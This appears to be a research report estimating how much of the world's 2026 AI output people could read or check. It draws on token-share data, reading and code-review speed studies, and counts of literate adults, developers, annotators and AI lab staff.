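Reasoning's share of output varies widely between models, even on the same tasks. Where *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* could measure it, the share ranged from 11% to 64%, and one model did not reason at all. *OpenGCUA* (2026), which had models operate real computers, found that reasoning was 20% of output for GPT-6 Astra and 68% for Qwen3.8-Max. On one workbook task, both models met the requirements, but GPT-6 Astra generated about 1,500 reasoning tokens and Qwen3.8-Max about 93,000.

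A middle value of 45% fits these results, although nearly all the direct counts come from agents. In chat, the share probably depends on how hard the questions are. The Decoder's *Google processed nearly one quadrillion tokens in June, doubling May’s total* cites the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which found that Gemini 2.5 Flash used about 17 times as many tokens as the previous version. If the extra tokens were all reasoning, they made up about 94% of what the new model used in those tests. Rewording an email would take much less reasoning.

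### Pictures, sound and text for machines

Pictures add far more to input than to output. An agent that uses a web browser may receive a screenshot of each page, along with the page's code and a compact text version. Chang and colleagues found that sending all three used 4.8 times as much input per step as sending the compact text alone. Subtracting input from the total already removes these tokens.

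The only audio company among the ten largest apps in Fradkin's data used less than 1% of the ten apps' combined tokens. But Google and the Chinese companies run large image, video and speech services that OpenRouter does not cover. The middle estimate is that 5% of the output left after removing reasoning is not text, which is a guess that allows for those services.

Text that only machines receive is harder to measure. *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction* (2026) points out that output counts include the instructions a model writes to its tools. In Zhu and colleagues' logs, an agent made nearly nine model calls for each user request, and most of them led to another tool call instead of an answer. Codex often wrote only about 40 tokens at a time, for example to wait for a command to finish. But some tool calls contain text that a person needs to read, such as new code that a developer may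 have to approve when an agent edits a file.

Agents also write summaries for their own use. When a session nears the limit of what the model can take in, the software has the model summarise the conversation and continues from the summary. Chang and colleagues counted 3,170 of these summaries in one day across 35,037 coding sessions. They averaged about 5,000 tokens each, or about 16 million in total, and users probably hadn't asked for any of them.

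Most chat output reaches a person, but businesses also use single requests to sort messages or extract data from documents, and those answers go straight into a database. No source here measures how much output is used this way. The middle estimate is that text for machines makes up a quarter of what remains after the other subtractions, with a range from a tenth to a half.

### Text that outsiders may not read

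Some AI text is hidden from users, so it would go unread however many readers there were. OpenAI and Anthropic charge users for reasoning tokens without showing them the reasoning, according to *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026). The logs that Zhu and colleagues collected contained the reasoning only in encrypted form. The developers could read the answers and code from their own sessions, but not the 36.8 million reasoning tokens that Codex wrote for them. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine can read its reasoning.

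Customers' privacy also prevents outsiders from reading text that the customers can read. Aubakirova and colleagues included OpenRouter staff, but they worked without the text of any prompt or reply. To learn what people used the models for, they relied on labels from an automatic classifier, which processed at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt. The classifier covered about 0.25% of prompts, from users who had agreed to share data in return for lower prices. Zhu and colleagues released their data to other researchers but removed the messages and the tool text.

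Hiring more people to read a large volume of text doesn't help if the text is private. If a hospital uses AI to write notes about its patients, its own staff may be almost the only people allowed to read them, even if many other literate adults have time. The estimate of visible output here includes such notes, because someone can read them, but excludes reasoning that the provider withholds.

### Low, middle and high estimates

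The output share depends on how much of the world's traffic comes from agents. The middle estimate starts from OpenRouter's mix in June 2026, when agents used 64% of the tokens. It assumes that output is 1% of agents' tokens, which is between the share in the developers' logs and the higher benchmark results.

For all other traffic it assumes 15%, about halfway between DeepSeek's 22% and the 8% that non-agent traffic on OpenRouter must have had in late 2025 for the overall figure to be 6%. The combined share is then 0.64 × 1% + 0.36 × 15%, or about 6%. With September's mix it would be about 4%, so 5% is a reasonable middle value for 2026.

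The low estimate of 2% uses September's mix of agent and other traffic, with output shares of 0.34% for agents and 8% for everything else. The high estimate assumes that agents use only a third of the world's tokens, which is possible because programmers are overrepresented among OpenRouter's customers. If all other traffic resembles DeepSeek's, the output share is 15%.

In the June calculation, agents process nearly two thirds of the tokens but write only about a tenth of the output. Lowering the share of agent tokens assumed to be output from 1% to 0.34% would therefore reduce output's share of all tokens by less than half a percentage point. The assumption that output makes up 15% of other traffic matters much more. At 8%, the overall share would fall to 3.5%, and at 22% it would rise to 8.6%.

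| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output, share of tokens processed | 2% | 5% | 15% |
| Reasoning, share of output | 65% | 45% | 25% |
| Pictures and sound, share of the remainder | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| Text for machines, share of what is then left | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| Visible output, share of tokens processed | 0.3% | 2% | 10% |
| Output, trillion tokens a day out of 700 | 14 | 35 | 105 |
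| Visible output, trillion tokens a day out of 700 | 2 | 14 | 70 |

The low and high columns for visible output each combine several assumptions that shift the estimate in the same direction, so the true value is more likely to be near the middle than near either end.

These shares also matter for Thompson's forecast that by June 2026 AI output would pass the 176 trillion tokens that people say and write each day. If output is 25% of the total, his figure, then a world total of 700 trillion tokens a day includes 175 trillion of output, about the same as the human figure. With a 5% share, output would be 35 trillion, a fifth of the human figure.

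## How fast can a person read AI output, and how much slower is checking it?

An average adult reads English for meaning at about 19,000 tokens an hour and checks code for errors at about 2,000, roughly a tenth of that speed. More than a century of experiments supports the reading rate, but the checking rate comes mainly from two studies of code written by people, from 2006 and 2009, because recent studies of AI-written code have mostly measured how long a review stays open instead of how fast the reviewer works.

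### Reading for meaning

Our estimate of reading speed starts from 238 words a minute, the average in *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019). Marc Brysbaert, a psychologist at Ghent University, combined 190 studies of silent reading, dating from 1901 to 2019, with 18,573 participants in total. The participants were healthy adults reading ordinary text in their native language, for comprehension or pleasure. He left out proofreading and studying for a test, so his average does not cover checking.

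Psychologists had usually quoted a reading speed of 300 words a minute. Brysbaert traces part of that figure to a much-cited table of ten skilled readers, who seem to have been students at MIT. The 95% confidence interval for his own average is 230 to 246 words a minute. Individuals vary much more. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute, and the slower readers do not generally understand more.

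The figure of 238 words a minute is probably a little high for all literate adults, because most of the participants were university students. When Henry and colleagues tested students and other local people on short texts, the students averaged 248 words a minute and the others 218. People also read more slowly in a second language. Dutch speakers proficient in English read a novel 17% more slowly in English than in Dutch, and Japanese students who understood most of an easy English text read it at only 139 words a minute.

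Experiments also keep people on task. Daniel and Woody gave 298 students a textbook chapter to read. Those in the laboratory finished in 34 minutes, while those at home reported taking 69 and understood it no better.

Fiction goes faster, at about 260 words a minute, according to a small study in which Brysbaert had 48 regular readers time themselves on their next book. The difference matches the length of the words, which average 4.2 letters in English fiction and 4.6 in non-fiction. Brysbaert therefore suggests a correction for any English text:

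expected words per minute = 238 × 4.6 / average word length

A person would read an AI-written technical report, with words averaging 5.4 letters, at an estimated 203 words a minute. Britton and colleagues measured 182 words a minute for difficult passages with words of about that length, and 262 for easy ones. Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, tend to break long words into more pieces, so as words get longer, the reading rate should fall less in tokens per minute than in words per minute.

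### Why faster reading costs understanding

A reader's eyes move in jumps and take in text only during the pauses between them. Brysbaert quotes a rough calculation by the psychologist Mark Seidenberg, in which the eyes pause about four times a second, or 240 times a minute, and see about seven letters clearly each time. That makes 1,680 letters a minute, or 280 words if each word takes up six characters including the space.

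*So Much to Read, So Little Time* (2016), a review by Keith Rayner and colleagues, concludes that readers are unlikely to double or triple their speed from about 250 words a minute and still understand a text as well. Speed-reading courses promise faster reading by training people to take in whole lines at a glance, but people's vision is blurred at the edges. Better eyesight would not remove the limit, because the brain also needs time to recognise words and fit them into a sentence.

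Some apps flash one word at a time in the same spot so that readers don't have to move their eyes. But readers sometimes look back at a passage they didn't understand, and Rayner and colleagues found that preventing this generally harms recall at higher speeds. Benedetto and colleagues had people read the opening chapter of a novel this way for more than 20 minutes, with a pause button. These readers averaged 200 words a minute, about the same as on paper, but scored worse on comprehension.

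Even under ideal laboratory conditions, people can read at most about 800 words a minute, or 64,000 tokens an hour, according to Education Progress. Anyone who appears to go much faster is skipping text. Brysbaert points out that a person who reads only the abstract of his 35,000-word article "reads" it at 42,000 words a minute. Skimming can still help readers decide what deserves attention, but counting the skipped pages as read would be misleading.

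### From words to tokens

The rate of 19,000 tokens an hour assumes 1.33 tokens per English word. *The Cognitive Divergence* (Eliav, 2026) uses the same ratio, which comes from a tokenizer that OpenAI has used for its GPT models. If another tokenizer split the same English text into 20% more tokens, a person reading at the same speed would read 22,800 tokens an hour. The token count of the AI's output would also rise by 20%, so the fraction a person could read would stay the same. The choice of tokenizer distorts the comparison only when the reading rate and the company's total are based on different tokenizers.

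Other languages need a separate conversion. Brysbaert collected reading speeds for several of them and estimated how many words each takes to translate 1,000 words of English. Dividing that word count by the reading speed gives the time to read the same message in each language.

| Language | Words a minute | Words needed for 1,000 English words | Minutes to read them |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 236 | 1,000 | 4.2 |
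| Chinese | 260 | 980 | 3.8 |
| Spanish | 278 | 1,025 | 3.7 |
| German | 260 | 975 | 3.8 |
| French | 214 | 1,062 | 5.0 |
| Arabic | 181 | 822 | 4.5 |
| Finnish | 195 | 764 | 3.9 |
| Korean | 226 | 692 | 3.1 |

The times for French and Korean come from six and five studies respectively, each with its own texts, so the large difference between them may partly reflect the texts. Liversedge and colleagues avoided this problem by giving English, Finnish and Chinese readers close translations of the same eight texts. The time per sentence did not differ significantly between languages, although the Finnish version had 1,301 words and the English 1,762. So for other languages, reading speed in tokens depends mainly on how many tokens it takes to express the same message.

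Chinese matters most because China accounts for 500 trillion of the 700 trillion tokens a day in the middle world estimate. Brysbaert's reading rate of 260 Chinese words a minute assumes about 1.5 characters a word, so it equals 23,400 characters an hour. That is 23,400 tokens an hour if the tokenizer gives each character its own token, or 15,600 if it gives each word one token. The English figure of 19,000 is about halfway between these, so using it for the whole world should not cause a large error.

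Code has more tokens per word than prose because symbols count as tokens too. The line "total = price * quantity" has three words but typically five tokens. Lines in real programs vary from blank lines and single brackets to much longer ones than this. Ten tokens a line is a round working assumption, and an error in it changes the checking rate in proportion.

### How fast can people check code?

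The most useful measurements come from the Personal Software Process, a training method in which programmers log their time, program size and the defects they find. *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) analysed two sets of these records, covering 371 and 246 programs. Review speed affected the share of defects that programmers caught, even after adjusting for their ability. At the recommended rate of 200 lines an hour or less, they caught more than half of the defects in code reviews and nearly two thirds in design reviews.

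A reviewer who checks 200 lines of code an hour, at ten tokens a line, checks 2,000 tokens an hour. At that rate, an agent's 20,000 tokens of code would take ten hours to check, compared with about an hour to read as many tokens of prose. A reviewer as good as the programmers in the study could still miss nearly half of the defects.

These programmers were also reviewing their own work, so they already knew what each part was supposed to do. Someone who checks an agent's code has to work that out first. But the agent may supply tests and explanations that a student's program lacked.

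The other much-cited figures come from Cisco, where 50 developers reviewed every change to a conferencing product for ten months, ending in 2006. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* summarises 2,500 of these reviews and recommends staying below 300 to 500 lines an hour. It concludes that a reviewer going faster than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all. The data came from the review software's own logs, and the company that sold the software analysed them.

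The article also advises against reviewing more than 200 to 400 lines at once. But the 2,500 reviews covered 3.2 million lines, an average of 1,280 each. At 400 lines an hour, an average review would have taken more than three hours. Either many reviewers ignored the limits or a few very large changes pulled up the average.

### What reviewers miss when they hurry or tire

Cisco's reviewers found about 15 defects an hour. If a reviewer found 15 an hour at any speed, reviewing 300 lines an hour would turn up 50 defects per 1,000 lines, the minimum the article says to expect in new code. At 1,000 lines an hour, the reviewer would find only 15 per 1,000 lines, missing 70% of the defects if the code contained 50 per 1,000 lines.

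The calculation overstates how well slow review works, since Kemerer and Paulk's programmers missed many defects even at 200 lines an hour. It may also exaggerate the harm from speed. People go faster through simple code, which has fewer defects, so a reviewer who finds few defects at high speed may not have missed any. Kemerer and Paulk's study is better evidence of the effect of speed because it allowed for other causes.

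The online textbook *Modern Code Review* supports keeping changes below 400 lines by citing a study by Mariotto and colleagues of 212,687 proposed changes, in which 66% to 75% of all detected defects were in changes of 200 to 400 lines. But that percentage depends on how much code arrived in changes of that size, and it doesn't measure what share of the defects in a large change reviewers missed.

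AgileConnection recommends that reviewers stop after 60 to 90 minutes, when performance at any work that needs concentration starts to drop. A person who checks 200 lines in the first hour is therefore unlikely to check 1,600 equally well in an eight-hour day.

Eliav's estimate for ordinary documents is much more pessimistic. He calculates that the amount of text a person can take in from one document under typical digital conditions fell from 16,000 tokens in 2004 to 1,800 in 2026. He starts from screen-tracking data in which office workers spent an average of 47 seconds on one application before switching. But the estimated fall also depends on how often people return to a document and how much they reread. He assumed those values instead of measuring them, so his result is a poor basis for a checking rate.

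Reviewers may also become less careful over many separate reviews. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code by AI agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their comments on particular lines fell by 22%. The code changes did not get smaller, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. The study attributes the shift to growing workloads, which led people to approve agents' changes out of habit. But some reviewers may have learned which mistakes an agent rarely makes, and a reviewer who comments less can still be reading closely.

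Reviewers also miss bugs in code written by people. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study of Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, in which 54% of reviews missed bugs in changes that were then approved.

### Is AI-written code slower to check?

An eye-tracking experiment comes closest to measuring this directly. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) asked 32 software professionals to review four short Python files. People had written all of the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-written and rotated the labels between participants. Participants spent up to 60% longer looking at a complex passage when it had the AI label. Their eyes jumped about the same distance across the code with or without the label, which the researchers take to mean that they were no more thorough.

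The result shows how a label changes behaviour. It doesn't show whether AI code is harder to understand, because none of the code was written by AI. If the full 60% applied to a whole review, 200 lines an hour would drop to 125. The files averaged 77 lines and each review lasted at most ten minutes, so anyone who finished a file of average length covered at least 460 lines an hour. But the researchers had chosen self-contained code to fit the time limit and told participants that they would not be assessed, so that pace is closer to reading code than to checking it.

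Most studies of real projects record elapsed time, which includes hours when nobody is looking at the code. *Habituation at the Gate* found that as reviewers gained experience, their reviews took 3.5 times as long to arrive, even though they wrote fewer comments. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the median time to merge an agent's change into the project rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two or three hours in early 2026. Over the same period, far fewer agent changes were merged without review, so part of the increase may come from people starting to review them.

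*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) likewise measures review time from the first human comment or review until the change was merged or closed. If a change waits overnight for its author to reply, those hours count as review time, although the reviewer may have spent only ten minutes on it.

Counting rounds of review, rather than elapsed time, leaves out the time spent waiting. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. If every round took equally long, a reviewer who checks 200 lines of human-written code an hour would check about 180 lines of AI-generated code. This difference is small compared with the tenfold gap between reading and checking.

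Reviewers also spend their time differently when AI wrote the code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) asked 239 reviewers to rank eight activities by the time they spend on them. Running the code or trying it out rose from an average rank of 5.98 for human-written changes to 4.91 for AI-written ones, while writing feedback fell. Ranks can't be converted into minutes, but these suggest that measuring review in lines read per hour leaves out a growing part of the job.

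AI can also help with checking. *DeputyDev* (2025), a company's trial of an AI review assistant, reports that average review time per line fell by up to 42%. A 42% cut would raise a rate of 200 lines an hour to about 345. The saving is useful only if reviewers still find the errors, and they could save as much time by relying on the assistant and reading less themselves.

### Checking prose

The tenfold gap between reading and checking comes partly from comparing code with prose. The gap is probably smaller for prose alone, but nobody seems to have measured how fast people check AI-written papers or proofs.

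Some old reading tests give a rough idea of checking speed because they asked people to find errors. In the Minnesota Speed of Reading test, each paragraph of about 52 words contained one word that spoiled its meaning, and students had to mark it. Students averaged 154 words a minute in 1928 and 130 in 1978, or roughly 12,000 and 10,000 tokens an hour. A false citation in a fluent paragraph would take much longer to catch, because the students knew that every paragraph had exactly one error and could find it without looking anything up.

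Studying a text to remember it is slower still. Dirix and colleagues found that students studied at 54 words a minute (about 4,300 tokens an hour) and read matched texts 3.5 times as fast, at 189. In the other studies Brysbaert lists, study speeds range from 39 to 171 words a minute, depending on the text and what students expected to be asked. Carefully checking an AI-written report might go at a similar pace, plus time to open its sources. Checking a mathematical proof could be far slower, since a single line may take an hour to verify.

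### Working rates

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, words a minute | 175 | 238 | 300 |
| Reading, tokens an hour | 14,000 | 19,000 | 24,000 |
| Checking, lines of code an hour | 125 | 200 | 500 |
| Tokens per line | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Checking, tokens an hour | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |

The reading rates cover the normal range for adults who are paying attention. Distraction is better treated as fewer reading hours than as a slower speed, because otherwise the same lost time could count twice.

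The low checking rate allows for the extra time people spent on code labelled as AI-written and for short lines. The high rate uses Cisco's upper limit and is a little above the speed at which Dirix's students studied prose. A reviewer who checks code faster than 5,000 tokens an hour will probably miss many of the errors.

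## How many people could read it, and for how many hours?

About 5.5 billion people aged 15 or over can read. If each of them spent an hour a day on AI output, they could read about 105 trillion tokens a day. The world's roughly 30 million software developers could read 0.57 trillion in the same hour, and the staff of the leading AI laboratories, about 10,000 people, could read 1.5 billion in a full working day. The count of literate adults is fairly reliable, but published counts of developers differ by a factor of nearly seven, and nobody seems to have counted how many people worldwide are paid to judge AI output.

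### All literate adults

The UN projects a world population of 8.30 billion for 2026, according to Statistics Times' *Demographics of World*, with about 2.0 billion of them under 15. The UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026) puts the literacy rate for everyone else at 88% in 2024, up from 86% in 2015. The pool is therefore:

6.3 billion × 0.88 = 5.5 billion

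UN DESA's *Advancing inclusive education in a digital world* reports that 739 million adults and young people lacked basic literacy in 2024. The world had 8.16 billion people that year, 2.0 billion of them under 15, according to the UN estimates summarised in Liu (2024), *How many children under 5 worldwide?* Subtracting both groups leaves 5.4 billion readers, and population growth since then explains most of the difference from the previous estimate. The agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because both figures probably come from the same UNESCO literacy rate. The 739 million is almost exactly 12% of the people aged 15 or over in 2024.

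UNESCO sets a low bar for literacy, counting anyone who can read and write, with understanding, a short, simple sentence about everyday life (Montoya, *SDG 4.6.2*). Our World in Data's *Literacy rates among adults* (2026) warns that literacy rates don't show whether someone could fill out a job application or follow health instructions. A typical chatbot answer is at least as hard to read as those.

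School results suggest roughly how much smaller the pool might be. In 2019, 58% of pupils worldwide reached a minimum reading level by the end of primary school. If the same share of people aged 15 or over could read an ordinary page comfortably, the pool would be 3.7 billion instead of 5.5 billion. That is probably too low, since many pupils improve after primary school. The 5.5 billion also leaves out about 690 million children aged 10 to 14, many of whom read well.

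### Software developers

Evans Data's *Global Developer Growth and AI Adoption*, an undated page from a market research firm, gives 27 million developers. SlashData's *Global Developer Population* (2025), from another research firm, gives 48.4 million for the third quarter of 2025. GitHub's *Octoverse* (2025), the annual report of the website where many programmers store and share their code, gives more than 180 million.

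GitHub's figure is the highest because it counts accounts. One person can have separate accounts for work and private projects, and someone who signed up for a single course may never have written code again. GitHub says India added more than 5 million developers in a year, over 14% of all new accounts. So the site gained roughly 36 million accounts that year, about as many as all the professional developers in SlashData's count.

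Bilic Arar's *There are 47 Million Developers in the World* reports that SlashData estimated there were 47 million developers at the start of 2025, of whom 36.5 million were professionals and the rest amateurs. SlashData combines activity on GitHub and the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow with employment statistics and its own surveys, each of more than 10,000 developers. It doesn't use downloads or internet addresses, because one person testing software on several machines would be counted several times.

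Excluding amateurs closes about half the gap between SlashData's and Evans Data's estimates. Timing may explain some of the rest, because SlashData's count of professionals rose from 21.8 million to 36.5 million in about three years and must have passed 27 million along the way.

A reasonable working estimate is that 30 million people could review code as part of their job. Using SlashData's full count of 48.4 million developers would raise the estimated reading capacity by about 60%, and using the number of GitHub accounts would multiply it by six.

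### People paid to judge AI output or online content

Data annotators label examples for AI systems to learn from, and some of them rate or correct what a model has written. AFP (2025) reported that millions of people worldwide do this kind of work. But many of them label pictures, which involves almost no reading. One Kenyan labeller told AFP about spending whole days outlining wounds in photographs of dead bodies.

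A narrower count, of AI trainers only, is much smaller. *Teaching AI to think* (Cunningham, 2026), an article for the hiring platform Deel, puts it at more than 70,000 people across over 600 organisations at the end of 2025. Trainers label data, give feedback on AI output and help refine how systems respond. The article describes the job as the fastest-growing on Deel's platform, so the count may miss people who found the work elsewhere.

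Annotation supported nearly 200,000 flexible "earning opportunities" and about 9,000 full-time jobs in the United States alone in 2024, according to an Oxford Economics study summarised in Scale AI's *Beyond the Algorithm* (2025). Scale AI, which sells annotated data, commissioned the study. One person might take up several of these opportunities, and the company puts the number of people in the tens of thousands. Of the annotators surveyed, 94% also had other work, studies or caring duties, so few of them can be reading AI output for eight hours a day.

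Ankers-Brailsford's *Outsourced, traumatised and uncredited* cites a much larger figure, a World Bank estimate that online gig work made up almost 12.5% of the global labour force in 2023. That covers every kind of job people find through online platforms, so it is useful only as an upper bound.

Content moderators decide whether posts break a platform's rules. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to report how many moderators they have, so these counts are the best documented in this group. TikTok had 3,738 moderators covering the EU in the first half of 2026, down from 6,354 in October 2024, according to Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026). That is one moderator for about 50,000 monthly users. Most of what they check is presumably video, so their hours add little to the capacity for reading text.

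The working figure of one million people paid to judge text is a guess. It is 14 times the Deel count, and it fits AFP's "millions" of workers only if most of them label pictures, sound or video. The true number could easily be several times higher or lower.

### Staff at frontier AI laboratories

The research group Epoch AI says the laboratories that build the most advanced models employ "on the order of 10,000" people in total, in a footnote to its late-2025 estimate of how many human workers AI could match. The real number could be several thousand or a few tens of thousands, and it has probably grown since. Fewer people study what the models write, because the total includes staff in sales, law and administration.

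Even so, this small pool matters because its members may be the only people who can read hidden reasoning and the text that models write during training.

### How long do people read?

The best evidence on hours is the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026). In 2025 its interviewers phoned about 6,100 people aged 15 or over and asked each to list their activities from the previous day. The average American slept for 9.0 hours and was awake for 15. They spent 5.2 of those waking hours on leisure, including 2.6 on television.

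Americans aged 15 and over spent an average of 16 minutes a day reading for pleasure, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Americans age 15 and over read for an average of 16 minutes* (2026). People aged 15 to 34 read for about 10 minutes and those aged 65 or over for 32. PsyPost's *New research reveals startling drop in reading for pleasure among Americans* describes an analysis of 236,270 of the Bureau's time diaries, which found that the share of people who read for pleasure on a given day fell steeply between 2003 and 2023. Average reading time fell less steeply between 2014 and 2024, from 16 minutes a day to 15 for men and from 22 to 19 for women, according to the Bureau.

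Those 16 minutes leave out most of the reading people do. The survey records only the main activity at any time, so it counts a lawyer reading a contract as working and someone reading messages during a film as watching television. Other categories give a rough idea of the missing time. Americans spent 13 minutes a day on computers for leisure other than games, 11 on phone calls, mail and messages, and 12 on homework and research. Adding reading for pleasure brings the total to about 53 minutes. This includes some time spent on calls and videos, but excludes everything people read at work.

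People in the survey work an average of 3.0 hours a day, counting weekends and those without jobs. If they read for a quarter of that time, which is only an assumption, that adds 45 minutes of reading. Americans may therefore already read for one to two hours a day, almost none of it in long stretches.

An hour a day of AI output is thus plausible for people who make it a priority, but most of them would have to give up other reading or watch less television. Habits in other countries may be quite different, and a ten-minute change in average daily reading time would change the capacity of all literate adults by about 17 trillion tokens.

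Fifteen hours of reading a day is a physical limit that nobody could keep up. It leaves no time to eat, work or look after children, and readers' attention would fail long before the day ended. The figure is useful only for showing when a pool of readers would be too small even if they did nothing else.

### Reading capacity

Each capacity is the number of people, times their hours, times the 19,000 tokens an average adult reads in an hour. For all literate adults reading for one hour a day:

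5.5 billion × 1 × 19,000 = 104.5 trillion tokens a day

| Reader pool | People | Tokens read in 1 hour a day | In 8 hours | In all 15 waking hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All literate adults | 5.5 billion | 105 trillion | 840 trillion | 1.6 quadrillion |
| Software developers | 30 million | 570 billion | 4.6 trillion | 8.6 trillion |
| People paid to judge text | 1 million | 19 billion | 150 billion | 290 billion |
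| Frontier laboratory staff | 10,000 | 190 million | 1.5 billion | 2.9 billion |

If all literate adults spent 16 minutes a day reading AI output, the time Americans spend reading for pleasure, they could read about 28 trillion tokens a day. If they spent 5.2 hours a day, all the leisure time Americans have, they could read about 540 trillion.

The eight-hour column fits a working day, but AI systems also produce text at weekends. In the American survey, 81% of employed people worked on an average weekday and 30% on an average weekend day, which is about two thirds per day across the whole week. Applying that share to the laboratories cuts their reading capacity from 1.5 billion tokens a day to about 1 billion.

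The totals are lower still if people have to check code rather than just read it. At an assumed rate of 2,000 tokens of code an hour, 30 million developers could check 60 billion tokens a day if each spent an hour on it. The laboratories' entire staff could check 160 million tokens in an eight-hour day if all of them could program.

Paying people to read text also costs much more than having AI write it. Cunningham lists AI trainers' pay as ranging from $15 an hour for annotators in the Philippines to $100 for physicians. A person needs about 53 hours to read a million tokens, which would cost roughly $800 at the lower rate and $5,300 at the higher. Epoch AI used a price of $10 for a million tokens of output from OpenAI's GPT-5, so having a person read the text would cost about 80 to 500 times as much as having the model write it.

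### Why one reader cannot replace another

The pools overlap, so adding their capacities together would count some people's hours more than once. Every developer is also a literate adult, many laboratory staff are developers, and Scale AI's annotators include software engineers, teachers and health workers who have other jobs. An engineer who spends an hour in the evening rating chatbot answers may have an hour less for reviewing code.

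Literate adults, the largest pool of readers, don't all read the same languages. China accounts for 500 trillion of the 700 trillion tokens a day in the middle estimate of world volume, but it has only about a fifth of the world's literate adults. If each of them read for an hour a day, they could read about 22 trillion tokens a day. Literate adults elsewhere could read another 83 trillion, but if most of the text that AI writes in China is in Chinese, few of them could read it. Code is a partial exception because programmers everywhere use the same programming languages, though the comments and explanations around it are in Chinese or English.

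Content moderation shows how large such gaps can be. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) estimated what share of hateful posts Twitter's moderators could review in each language. It used the staff numbers Twitter reported for August to October 2023 and assumed that 31% of moderation work concerned hate speech. By this estimate, the moderators could review about 25% of hateful posts in German but only about 1% in Spanish, and those who read only German could not have helped with the Spanish posts.

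Twitter was not unusual. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compared six companies and found that smaller platforms left millions of EU users without a single moderator for their national language. Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic had far fewer moderators than English for the same amount of content across the platforms. INACH, a network of groups that monitor online hate, reviewed reports from Meta, TikTok, X and YouTube and likewise found limited moderator coverage of less widely spoken languages.

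The pools shrink again when the reading requires expertise. Nearly all of the 5.5 billion could read a recipe written by a chatbot, but few could say whether a proof is valid or a drug dose is safe. Pay rates for AI trainers partly reflect this, since a company wouldn't pay a physician $100 an hour for work that an annotator paid $15 an hour could do equally well. A developer who builds websites may be unable to judge a change to pacemaker software, and a developer new to a large project could need weeks to learn enough to review it.

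People also need many of those hours for other things. Developers, for example, already have more and more AI-written code to review. In September 2026, AI agents started 110 million pull requests on GitHub, which are proposed code changes that someone usually reviews before accepting. That was more than 40% of the total and about six times as many as in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026).

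If the agents' requests were spread evenly over 30 million developers, each developer would get nearly four a month. At half an hour per request, reviewing them would take almost two hours a month, up from about 20 minutes in March. That is still a small part of the roughly 20 hours a month a developer would have by reading for an hour each working day. But the work isn't spread evenly, and a maintainer with 200 requests waiting can't use the spare time of a developer at another company who has never seen the code.

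## What fraction of AI output could people read, and how sure is the answer?

If all literate adults had read for an hour a day in mid-2026, they could have read about three times as much as AI produced. The world's software developers, also reading for an hour a day, could have read less than 2% of the AI output. The staff of the leading AI laboratories, reading for a full working day, could have read about one token in 23,000. Each figure could be wrong by a factor of about four or more in either direction, so it is uncertain whether all literate adults together could have read everything. Under any plausible assumptions, developers and laboratory staff could have read only a small fraction.

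### The calculation for mid-2026

AI systems processed about 700 trillion tokens a day, of which about 5%, or 35 trillion, was output. For literate adults reading for one hour a day, the readable fraction is:

F = (5.5 billion × 1 × 19,000) / (700 trillion × 0.05) = 104.5 trillion / 35 trillion = 3.0

Reading all 35 trillion tokens would take about 1.8 billion hours a day. Split evenly, that is 20 minutes a day for each literate adult, slightly more than the 16 minutes Americans spend reading for pleasure. Alternatively, 230 million people could do it by reading eight hours a day, seven days a week.

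The table shows how the fraction changes with the output share, assuming eight hours of reading a day for people whose job could be reading AI output and one hour for everyone else.

| Reader pool | Output share 2% (14 trillion) | 5% (35 trillion) | 15% (105 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All literate adults, 1 hour | 750% | 300% | 100% |
| Software developers, 1 hour | 4.1% | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| People paid to judge text, 8 hours | 1.1% | 0.4% | 0.14% |
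| Frontier laboratory staff, 8 hours | 0.011% | 0.004% | 0.0014% |

At Thompson's assumed share of 25%, output would be 175 trillion tokens a day, and literate adults could read 60% of it in an hour.

The worldwide figure of 300% also combines very different figures for China and the rest of the world. If 5% of tokens are output, China's 500 trillion tokens include 25 trillion of output. Its literate adults could read 22 trillion in an hour, or just under 90% of that output. Under the same assumption, the rest of the world produces about 10 trillion output tokens and could read 83 trillion, so all of the spare capacity is outside China. The difference is smaller if many of the tokens China counts are for foreign customers.

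### Checking speed and visible output

Checking code at 2,000 tokens an hour is 9.5 times slower than reading, so if people checked the output at that speed, every fraction would be 9.5 times smaller. Counting only visible output, which excludes hidden reasoning, pictures, sound and text for machines, leaves about 14 trillion tokens a day and makes every fraction 2.5 times larger.

| Reader pool | Checking all output | Reading visible output | Checking visible output |
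|---|---|---|---|
| All literate adults, 1 hour | 31% | 750% | 79% |
| Software developers, 1 hour | 0.17% | 4.1% | 0.4% |
| People paid to judge text, 8 hours | 0.05% | 1.1% | 0.11% |
| Frontier laboratory staff, 8 hours | 0.0005% | 0.011% | 0.0011% |

The checking figure in the first row is hypothetical, because most literate adults can't program. People could also check much ordinary prose faster than the rate for code. Students who studied a text to remember it read 4,300 tokens an hour. At that rate, all literate adults could get through about two thirds of the total output by reading for an hour a day.

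Visible output is the least certain quantity in these tables, with a range of 2 trillion to 70 trillion tokens a day. In an hour, developers could read a little over a quarter of a day's output at the low end of that range and less than 1% at the high end.

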